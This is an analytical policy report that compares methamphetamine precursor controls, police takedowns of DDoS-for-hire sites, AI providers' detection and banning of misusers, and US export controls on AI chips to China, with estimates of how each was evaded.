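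It is less clear which government action caused the shortage. In August 1995, soon after the closures, a federal rule restricting ephedrine products took effect. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a review of 26 studies by Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray, reports that a research team led by James Cunningham credited the rule with falls of 48% to 71% in hospital admissions in California, Arizona and Nevada. The rule and the closures cannot each have caused the whole fall. In *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, Giommoni (2024) criticises the team for neglecting other explanations of sudden market changes. There is strong evidence that losing the ingredient disrupted the market, but weaker evidence that any particular law was responsible.

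### Restrictions on cold medicines

Each time Congress tightened controls on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine, it left some source of them unregulated. A 1988 act covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder but not as tablets. Later acts covered more kinds of medicine but exempted some packs sold in pharmacies. According to Dobkin and colleagues, producers switched after each act to whatever remained unregulated, and by 2004 many small laboratories depended on ordinary cold medicine.

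Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of these remedies. Most limited how much a customer could buy, required identification and made shops keep the products behind the counter. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had a law at the time to states that did not, adjusting for each state's own trend.

The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Most of the decline was in small laboratories, so domestic production fell by less, about 25%. Yet Dobkin and colleagues found no evidence of a higher price, fewer positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients, or fewer drug arrests. Mississippi went further in 2010 by requiring a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found fewer small laboratories there too, but no effect on the price, and suggested that production may have moved out of state.

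Imports explain much of this. Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, found that the controls led suppliers to switch to Mexican-made methamphetamine. By their estimates, which Giommoni and colleagues report, the controls at least doubled the cost of producing the drug in the United States. The imported share of the market rose from about 60% to between 75% and 85% near the Mexican border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest away. These extra imports made the price increase 62% to 83% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

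If total consumption stayed the same, the change in import shares means that domestic production fell by between a third and three fifths, well above the 25% that Dobkin and colleagues estimated. Both estimates imply far more displacement than crime prevention studies usually find.

Small producers also found ways around the rules. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US Congress's audit office, shows that police discoveries of laboratories, dump sites and equipment fell from over 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, then rose to more than 15,000 in 2010. Officials blamed the rise on a simpler production method that needed less of the restricted ingredient, and on groups whose members each bought the legal limit and pooled their purchases. Electronic sales tracking did not solve the problem, because each purchase was within the limit.

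By 2019 the count had fallen to 890, according to Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico’s domestic market*. The restrictions probably caused only part of this drop, since Mexican producers were by then selling a purer and cheaper drug, so people had less reason to make their own.

### Mexican producers change ingredients

Mexico also restricted the precursors. It cut imports of pseudoephedrine from late 2005, took action against a large importer in March 2007, and banned both pseudoephedrine and ephedrine for most purposes in 2008. The action against the importer had the largest measured effects. Giommoni and colleagues report that after it, treatment admissions fell 56% in Mexico, and the share of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past month fell 45%. Use had partly recovered by 2013.

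The U.S. Department of Justice reported that by late 2008 Mexican trafficking organisations were smuggling the restricted chemicals by new routes, importing related chemicals that the rules did not cover, and using other production methods. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* reports that by 2010 most of the methamphetamine available in the United States was made by a method based on a different chemical.

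The new method at first produced a weaker drug. Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues investigated whether the restrictions had brought these less potent types onto the American market in *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*. Producers then improved the method. Caulkins (2025) writes in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine* that the weaker mixture has now largely disappeared. He cites an average purity of 91% among street dealers, about the same as before the 1995 shortage, and finds that a gram costs roughly half as much as a gram of cocaine. Anyone who tested the substitute in its first year would have badly underestimated it.

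The producers who adapted were mostly large organisations, which could pay for chemists, smuggling routes and new equipment. In the Czech Republic, too, tighter rules in 2009 did not reduce arrests or poisonings, and researchers suggested that organised groups had taken over and were buying ingredients in neighbouring countries. Expertise can also cross borders. Tribuna's *ONU* (2026) reports a United Nations warning that Mexican cartels are exporting their production methods to Europe and Africa, and Horrell's *Mexican Meth Expertise Spreads to African Labs* (2026) describes their spread to African laboratories.

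The harm changed along with the producers. Small laboratories catch fire, poison their residents and leave toxic waste behind. GAO reports that they affected over 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011, and that the federal Drug Enforcement Administration spent more than $142 million cleaning up laboratories over roughly the same period. Closing them was a benefit even where drug use did not fall.

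Deaths among users, however, have risen. Midgette and Reuter (2024) link the increase to the move to large-scale production in Mexico, which they say made the drug stronger, cheaper and more available. American restrictions encouraged that move, but they are not to blame for all the deaths. Mexican production was already growing, and *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* (Montero, Bourgois and Friedman, 2022) links rising overdoses to people using methamphetamine with opioids.

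### Why some shortages lasted longer

Giommoni and colleagues counted 37 interventions in the studies they reviewed and judged 14 effective. The results differed clearly depending on where the government intervened.

| Where the government intervened | Interventions | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and pharmacies | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Closure of a diverting supplier | 2 | 2 |

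The gap is wider than it looks, since some retail restrictions count as successes only because they reduced the number of laboratories. Large producers did not buy their ingredients at pharmacies. Other rules failed because they covered chemicals that producers hardly used.

The size of the first shock seems to depend on how concentrated the supply is. Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success of 1995 to a concentrated supply, in a conclusion that Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*. They doubted that anyone could repeat the result for cocaine or heroin, whose sources are less centralised.

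Yet the longest effects in the review were for heroin and cocaine. After a 1989 rule on a chemical used to make heroin, the drug's price rose by 93% and the disruption lasted two to five years. After a 2006 rule on a cocaine-processing chemical, the price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no recovery over at least seven years. Methamphetamine controls typically worked for between four months and two years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine and heroin producers cannot move as easily and have fewer chemicals to choose from. On that view, the number of suppliers affects how large a control's effect is, and the available substitutes affect how long it lasts.

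The cocaine result needs confirmation, though. Every country gets its cocaine from South America, so if the American rule disrupted production there, prices should have jumped elsewhere too. Giommoni and colleagues propose this test, but nobody seems to have carried it out. The evidence is also old. The most recent intervention they reviewed dates from 2010, and chemists have since designed new ingredients to fall outside the rules.

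This kind of adaptation may not show up in total trade figures. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), which mainly covers ingredients for the opioid fentanyl, found that the volume of shipments stayed broadly stable after 2020 while the routes, companies and types of chemical changed.

Legal buyers cannot adapt in the same way. Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, conclude that the benefits of the controls probably outweighed the burdens at first. The benefits then shrank as producers adjusted, but people with colds still had to put up with the restrictions. A control can therefore start out worthwhile and later do more harm than good, even if the rule stays the same, which is a reason to set a date for reviewing it.

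### From chemicals to AI chips

Someone who expects controls on AI chips to follow the same course would argue roughly as follows:

1. Training a powerful model takes many advanced chips, which few companies can make.
2. Governments with authority over those companies can cut a developer off.
3. A developer without new chips falls behind at first.
4. If it has enough money and motivation, it will look for other suppliers, other kinds of chip and training methods that need fewer of them.
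5. These substitutes start out worse and then improve.
6. Developers that cannot afford the search give up, which leaves fewer and larger ones.

By this reasoning, chip controls would temporarily delay AI development, and the developers who remained afterward would depend less on the governments that had cut them off.

The methamphetamine evidence supports the claims about substitution and size fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how long the delay would last. Mexican producers could switch to a chemical that somebody already made. Advanced chips are far harder to manufacture, and a country that loses access to them may need many years to build an equivalent industry, even if smuggled and weaker chips partly replace them sooner. The effect of losing access could therefore last longer than any of the methamphetamine shortages.

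Algorithmic progress works in the opposite direction. Small drug producers found a method that needed less of the restricted ingredient, and in AI this happens constantly, whether or not anyone is evading a control. Suppose a control leaves a developer with a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the developer makes up the loss in

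ln(10) / ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years

At a threefold rate, it would take 2.1 years. The control would preserve the lead of competitors with more computing power but would not keep the developer below a fixed level of danger for long.

Chips also differ from chemicals in that training does not use them up. A drug producer who loses a supplier soon runs out, but a developer can keep using the chips it already has, so a cut-off takes effect more slowly. Users consume methamphetamine, so producers have to keep making it, and each month of shortage in 1995 kept some people out of hospital even though the market later recovered. A trained model remains usable once it is made, so an 18-month delay reduces later harm only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

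## Attack-for-hire websites

Drug producers who lost an ingredient had to find new suppliers, chemists and equipment, which took months or years. People who sell digital services can recover much faster, because they can move a website to a new address in hours. Websites that sell denial-of-service attacks are a good test of what police can do against sellers who can recover this quickly, since anyone can buy an attack for a few dollars and researchers can count the attacks.

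### What the attacks do and who buys them

A denial-of-service attack sends a website or an internet connection so much traffic that it can no longer respond to genuine users. Attack-for-hire sites, often called *booters*, sell these attacks to customers, who need no technical skill. Prices start at a few dollars, and about $20 buys a month of unlimited attacks, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025). A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes. It is usually too weak to stop a major website, but it can cut off a home or an unprotected server.

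Police believe most customers are minors. Some knock opponents off online games, and others have disrupted online exams at school. Many wrongly think this is legal, and the operators encourage the mistake by claiming to sell tools for testing a network's strength. Police have therefore tended to prosecute operators and warn customers.

Many small sites resell attacks that a larger site carries out. Vu and colleagues logged the automated requests that sites still received after police seized them, and ten providers accounted for 97% of the requests. Closing one large provider can therefore disable other sites that police have not seized.

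### Court sentences, closures and advertisements

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, compared several kinds of police action. They counted attacks with decoy servers, which record attempts to use them in an attack, and modelled the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019:

ln(expected attacks) = trend + season + β × (1 in the weeks after an event, otherwise 0)

A coefficient β means that the number of attacks changed by a proportion of e^β − 1. For a set of closures in December 2018, β was −0.393, which means 32% fewer attacks than expected. The last column below multiplies each fall by its duration to give the number of weeks without attacks that would have had the same effect, given the usual number of attacks at the time.

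| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent weeks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its section for attack sites (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| A British court sentences a man linked to the site vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest site, and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
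| A US court sentences a creator of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The forum's decision, which followed a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent, had the largest effect relative to the usual number of attacks at the time. The forum was where customers found and compared sites, so the decision affected many sellers at once. However, police in about a dozen countries also arrested 34 people in an operation against customers in December 2016, during those 13 weeks, which may explain part of the fall in attacks. The FBI's closures prevented more attacks in total, because attacks were about three times as common by late 2018.

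Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases had no consistent effect. Their timeline marks six sentencings, only two of which coincided with a measurable fall. Harsher sentences did not have a greater effect. A 24-month sentence for a British site operator had no measurable effect, while the two sentences that coincided with a fall, shown in the table, were a suspended term and six months of home confinement. Six cases are too few to settle the matter, particularly as other events were disrupting the market around the time of the Mirai sentence.

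Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell below the model's prediction and then matched them to known events. Because they had more than a dozen events to choose from, some matches could be coincidence. The best reason to believe the matches for the larger falls is that a separate dataset, built from the running totals of attacks that sites publish to attract customers, shows falls at the same times.

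The British police campaign was much cheaper, costing a few thousand pounds by Vu and colleagues' estimate. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling young people who searched for attack sites that the attacks were illegal. In 2017 the trend line for attacks had a slope of 3.2 for British targets and 5.3 for American ones. During the campaign the British slope fell to −0.1 while the American slope rose to 6.8.

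Attacks on British targets began to rise again a few months after the advertisements stopped. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results. The comparison also relies on one country, and a British court issued the vDOS sentence just as the advertisements began. That sentence may also have slowed the growth in attacks, but a brief reaction to it is unlikely to have kept growth flat for more than half a year.

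Collier and colleagues think the advertisements worked by undermining a common belief that buying an attack is harmless and effectively legal. They doubt that customers were weighing the risk of punishment. In situational crime prevention, this would be an example of removing an excuse. It would explain why the campaign seemed to keep new customers away without changing what existing customers did.

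### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022, police seized the domains of 48 sites, about half of those operating at the time. US prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. In May 2023, police seized 11 sites, nine of which they had also seized in December.

Of the 48 sites in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 sites in the second wave returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. Customers were slower to return, and the new addresses attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones.

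Vu and colleagues used four data sources to measure the effect on attacks. The percentages below are converted from the coefficients in their models, and an asterisk marks a result that chance alone would rarely produce. The last column covers Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

| Source | After December 2022 (95% range) | After May 2023 | Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy servers | −39%* (−62% to −3%) | +27% | −37%* |
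| AmpPot, a second network of decoys | −43%* (−63% to −13%) | −33% | +24% |
| NETSCOUT, alerts from a security firm's customers | −16%* (−26% to −4%) | +3% | −18%* |
| Totals published by the sites | −13%* (−20% to −5%) | 0% | −9% |

The NETSCOUT row covers the type of attack most associated with these sites. Other attacks in the same data did not fall significantly.

Vu and colleagues report that attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave, for at most about six weeks. They warn that this is an upper limit on the takedown's effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. The last column shows that in two of the four sources, an ordinary Christmas brought a fall about as large as the one after the takedown. Attacks fell in all four sources together only in 2022, so the takedown probably had some effect, but nobody can say how much.

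The second wave had no clear effect. The decoy data are too noisy to rule out a moderate effect, but the other two sources show almost no change.

Few customers returned to the seized sites, but attacks recovered because the two largest sites survived both waves and small new sites opened. The two largest sites accounted for more than half of all attacks that sites reported.

The December 2018 closures had followed a similar course. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined traffic from a major internet exchange and two service providers, and also found only a temporary reduction. Collier and colleagues wrote that the reduction lasted ten weeks, while Vu and colleagues later put it at about six. By early 2019 one surviving site had about 60% of the market. Some sellers appear to have switched to a kind of attack that the decoys cannot detect, so part of the measured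 fall may reflect a change of method rather than fewer attacks.

The 2022 operation also tried to make customers distrust the market. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake attack sites that showed a warning to people who registered. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, though interest faded within about a week of its peak. According to *Taking Down Booters*, Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the research by Vu and colleagues, the hope was that people would wonder whether the next site they joined belonged to the police.

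This may have worked to some extent. Five years earlier, users of HackForums had mostly mocked the ability of British police, and after the operation more of them wrote about the risk of arrest. But few posts mentioned this risk, and people who fear arrest may stop discussing attacks in public.

### Police operations in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 US authorities seized nine more domains while Poland arrested four site administrators. Several of the four had run sites that the United States had seized before, according to the US Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*, so losing a domain had evidently not persuaded them to stop.

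The largest operation against customers came in April 2026. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* quotes Europol, the European Union's police agency, as saying that 21 countries took part, sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters, arrested four people and took down 53 domains. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) adds that seized databases held details of more than three million accounts. Police also bought search advertisements, had more than 100 web addresses removed from search results, and posted warnings on the blockchains that record customers' cryptocurrency payments.

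These are counts of police activity and do not show whether attacks fell. Seventy-five thousand warnings for three million accounts is one for every 40, which gives a rough idea of a customer's risk. The risk of prosecution is far lower, even for operators. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* reports that prosecutors in Anchorage and Los Angeles had charged just over 11 people in four years, and that authorities had seized more than 100 domains.

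In September 2026 the Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which advertised itself as the longest-running site of its kind. The department had already seized one of the site's domains in 2022 (Greig 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). One security firm counted more than 550,000 users on the site.

### Why certainty deters more than severity

The weak effect of court sentences fits a broader pattern in criminology. In a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of getting caught deters crime more than the harshness of the punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost.

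Longer sentences deter less than the formula q × L implies, partly because they add years in the distant future, which an impulsive person hardly considers. Getting caught also has many consequences that don't depend on the sentence, such as a teenager's parents finding the police at their door. Few people know what sentence a crime carries, but they may well know somebody who has received a warning.

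Severity still matters in some cases. A penalty has to be large enough to notice, so replacing a trivial fine with a serious one can deter people. Very long sentences can also have some effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for a third, and economists found that they were arrested less often than similar offenders. But imprisoning people for so long cost a great deal for each crime prevented.

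Publicity about punishment can backfire. Collier and colleagues cite research by Isak Ladegaard that found drug sales on hidden online markets rose after a widely reported sentence. When Dutch police led the closure of Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, apparently in revenge.

The studies of attack-for-hire sites give only indirect evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime. Closing a site reduces the opportunity to buy attacks without punishing any customer, and the British advertisements seem to have changed people's beliefs about the law. The 75,000 warnings would be a more direct test if researchers could compare the recipients' later behavior with that of similar users who received no warning.

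### Detecting and banning people who misuse AI

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can in principle detect misuse more reliably than police can detect when someone buys an attack. It can monitor a customer's prompts, the model's outputs, how often the customer uses the model and who pays. It can then close the account within minutes, so the penalty is likely and fast.

The penalty is also small, because a banned user can open another account. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's legal actions, describes how the group Storm-1152 created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to criminals. When Microsoft seized the group's websites in December 2023, sign-up traffic fell by about 60%. The group tried to rebuild, and Microsoft filed a second lawsuit the following July. A ban deters more if a new account is hard to get,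 for example because the company checks identities or recognises a blocked payment card.

Offenders can also use someone else's account. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court over the abuse of its AI services. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Masada alleges in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group collected customers' login credentials from public websites, used them to log in to AI accounts, altered what the services would do, and resold access. In such a case, the AI company's records point first to the customer whose credentials the group stole.

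Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into people who created the tools, people who supplied them and people who used them, often to make sexual images of celebrities. This structure resembles the attack-for-hire market, where a few skilled suppliers serve many unskilled customers. Microsoft cut off the network's access, strengthened its own safeguards and obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but did not name them because criminal investigations might follow.

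Microsoft argues that the lawsuit was a powerful deterrent. Its evidence is that members speculated about who would be named and that several apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. This suggests that they were frightened and no longer trusted each other. But others published the lawyers' personal details, and Microsoft gives no figures for misuse before and after the seizure. One of the emails claimed that a single service had more than 3,500 users. If that is even roughly right, almost all customers faced no public consequences.

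Microsoft's list of cases, which runs to June 2026, includes seized domains for Storm-2139 but no arrest or judgment. For two other groups, it lists arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt, so civil lawsuits like these can lead to punishment when local authorities cooperate.

### When the model runs on private hardware

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no provider to monitor them and no account to lose. Misuse can still come to light when they buy equipment, contact a victim or collect the money. If these chances are independent, the overall probability of detection is

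q = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)

A fraudster who uses a hosted model might face a 30% chance that the provider detects the fraud, a 10% chance that a bank notices the payments, and a 10% chance that a victim's report leads police to the culprit. If these chances are independent, the overall chance of detection is 43%. If the fraudster moves to a private model, the provider can no longer detect the fraud, and the overall chance falls to 19%. To keep the expected penalty the same, lawmakers would have to more than double the punishment, and the evidence on severity suggests that this would deter less than the lost detection did.

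The alternative is to improve detection elsewhere. Raising the chances of detection by the bank and through victims' reports from 10% to 25% each would bring the total back to 44%. This is a realistic aim for fraud and extortion, because criminals must contact victims and receive money whichever model they use. The formula somewhat overstates the total, though, since someone who hides well from a bank probably hides well from the police too.

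The attack-for-hire market offers some support for focusing on payments. When PayPal closed accounts linked to vDOS, only 11% of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The site probably remained profitable, but it became less convenient for casual buyers. These buyers also took few precautions. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a known public proxy, a service that hides the visitor's IP address, and none came through Tor, an anonymity network.

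Tracing offenders through their victims and payments is much less useful when the first visible sign is a disaster. A person who uses a private model to help prepare a biological attack may collect no money and contact nobody beforehand, so suspicious purchases might be the only warning. Someone who expects to die in the attack has little reason to fear a later penalty, however certain it is. Detection can still stop that person, but only if it comes early enough for someone to intervene.

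People under a state's protection may expect to be caught and still have little to fear. Collier and colleagues suggest that closing Webstresser had no clear effect in Russia because Russia is unlikely to extradite anyone. That is plausible, but their figures do not establish it. Attacks showed no clear fall in Britain either, even though police there arrested one of the alleged administrators, and attacks on Russian targets fell by 33% after the December 2018 closures. The stronger reason why protected attackers may have little to fear is that a foreign court can seize a domain or freeze a payment, but needs the protecting government's cooperation to arrest someone. If that government ordered the attack, any effective threat has to be aimed at the government itself.

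## Export controls on AI chips

A government can also limit what a rival state is able to build without catching or punishing anyone there. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to Chinese companies to slow their development of advanced AI for military and civilian use. Those companies have since bought chips designed to fall just under the limits, obtained others through smugglers, rented chips abroad, turned to Chinese-made chips and trained models with less computing power. US officials have tried to close several of these routes, often years after they opened, and have reopened one.

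### Why chips are a chokepoint

Chips are easier to control than anything else an AI developer needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the three reasons usually given: training uses so much electricity and equipment that outsiders can detect it, governments can block access to the chips, and inspectors can count both the chips and the operations they perform. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to control because people can copy them and send them abroad in minutes.

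Few companies can supply the chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones sold outside China. To print the circuits, TSMC needs a type of lithography machine that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. American rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can block a sale between two foreign companies.

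### Redesigned chips

The first rule restricted chips that exceeded two limits, one on calculating speed and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers two legal chips, the A800 and then the H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted models but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months.

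In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using data exchange speed to decide which chips to control, so a chip's calculating speed alone could put it under the controls. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fast memory but only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed. The H20 is therefore much better at running models than at training them, and it replaced only part of the capability the rule had blocked.

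The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then let sales resume a few months later. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. The Wire China (2026) called this a reversal of years of export policy.

Epoch AI's figures imply that legal imports and Chinese-made chips together gave China about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.

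### Smuggling through third countries

Early estimates of smuggling were small. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of restricted chips into China in 2023, or possibly a few thousand (CNAS 2023). *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS 2025) estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

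The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. China also had 1.2 million from legal and domestic sources, so smuggled chips would make up about a third of its computing power at the median estimate, a fifth at the low end, and more than half at the high end.

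Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. The first adds up alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Courts have not tested most of these allegations, and the total excludes undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of known sellers by the size of their deals. It uses press investigations and part of an earlier CNAS estimate, so the CNAS and Epoch AI figures are not fully independent.

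Trade statistics are a separate source of evidence on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain some of this gap, but it is roughly what we would expect if smugglers were hiding shipments from Malaysian customs.

American prosecutors have brought several large cases. In December 2025 they announced Operation Gatekeeper, which targeted a network that allegedly tried to export at least $160 million of chips. Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025) describes how workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with ones for an invented brand. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty, and the government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, according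 to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

In March 2026 prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026).

At $26,000 each, 660,000 H100s would cost about $17 billion. Operation Gatekeeper would account for about 1% of that trade, and the Supermicro allegations for about 15%. It is hard to work out a smuggler's chance of arrest from these figures, but most of the trade seems to have gone ahead.

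Inspections have also failed. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen cites a press investigation which found that smugglers who were warned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other machines.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Smuggling can be hard to tell apart from legal renting, as the case of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed shows. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation in 2023, and that the company became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

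Reuters reviewed internal records that list $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted hardware. Some of the largest were with a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), one entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and another is an order worth $1.52 billion for 440, both about $3.45 million per system. If the systems were of the same kind, the customer was putting up roughly the full price of the hardware in advance, which is closer to buying than to ordinary renting.

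The records don't show who used the chips or whether any reached China, but other evidence suggests that some did. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty racks and no chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*).

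On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that three men diverted servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, among others. According to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. The company has denied wrongdoing.

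Five days earlier, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had testified before the Senate Banking Committee. He acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with the law and found no proof against Megaspeed. He blamed the supply chain, in which chips pass through several companies after Nvidia sells them.

Huang also explained why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before installation, and that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look inside every box. Even a seller that wanted to find diverted chips would have had trouble, and Nvidia earned money on every sale.

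Senators from both parties criticised Nvidia, and some also blamed the government. At a Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of risking national security for profit and asked why officials had allowed it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Commerce Department investigators had requested Nvidia's Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia cut the company off that June (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The government did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, about 18 months after the request.

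### Computing rented abroad

For most of this period, a Chinese company could use restricted chips remotely without smuggling any. The Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), decided in 2009 that selling computing over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that data centres could therefore rent out chips to customers in countries where shipping the chips would have required a licence.

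The amount of compute Chinese companies rent is the least certain figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is nearly half of the about 20 million sold worldwide since 2022.

Limited evidence suggests that the true figure is nearer the bottom of the range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents for all computing available to China, including Western cloud services. Subtracting the 1.9 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for chips inside the country would leave 0.8 million abroad. However, the two estimates may cover different dates, so the difference could have other causes.

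### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS issued an interim final rule that took effect immediately, while the public could still comment on it. According to the agency's announcement, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese.

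"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A company could train a capable model without exceeding this limit. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 chips could supply in five months. The limit applies to linked data centres combined, but a company could rent just under 760 chips at each of several unconnected sites. These sites would lack the fast connections between them that large training runs need.

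The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme that would have covered such countries, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the scheme, and the new rule formally repeals most of it.

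Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Lawyers have found several points to dispute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions give data centres an obvious defence. The rule also requires that a supplier "know" about the use, which may be hard to prove after several resales.

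Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a simpler criticism after Huang's closed-door interview there. He asked why the administration had not adopted rules against smuggling, had not rejected applications to sell the H200 and had not told Nvidia of its concerns about Megaspeed. It is odd to restrict the renting of chips in Malaysia while licensing the sale of similar chips to China.

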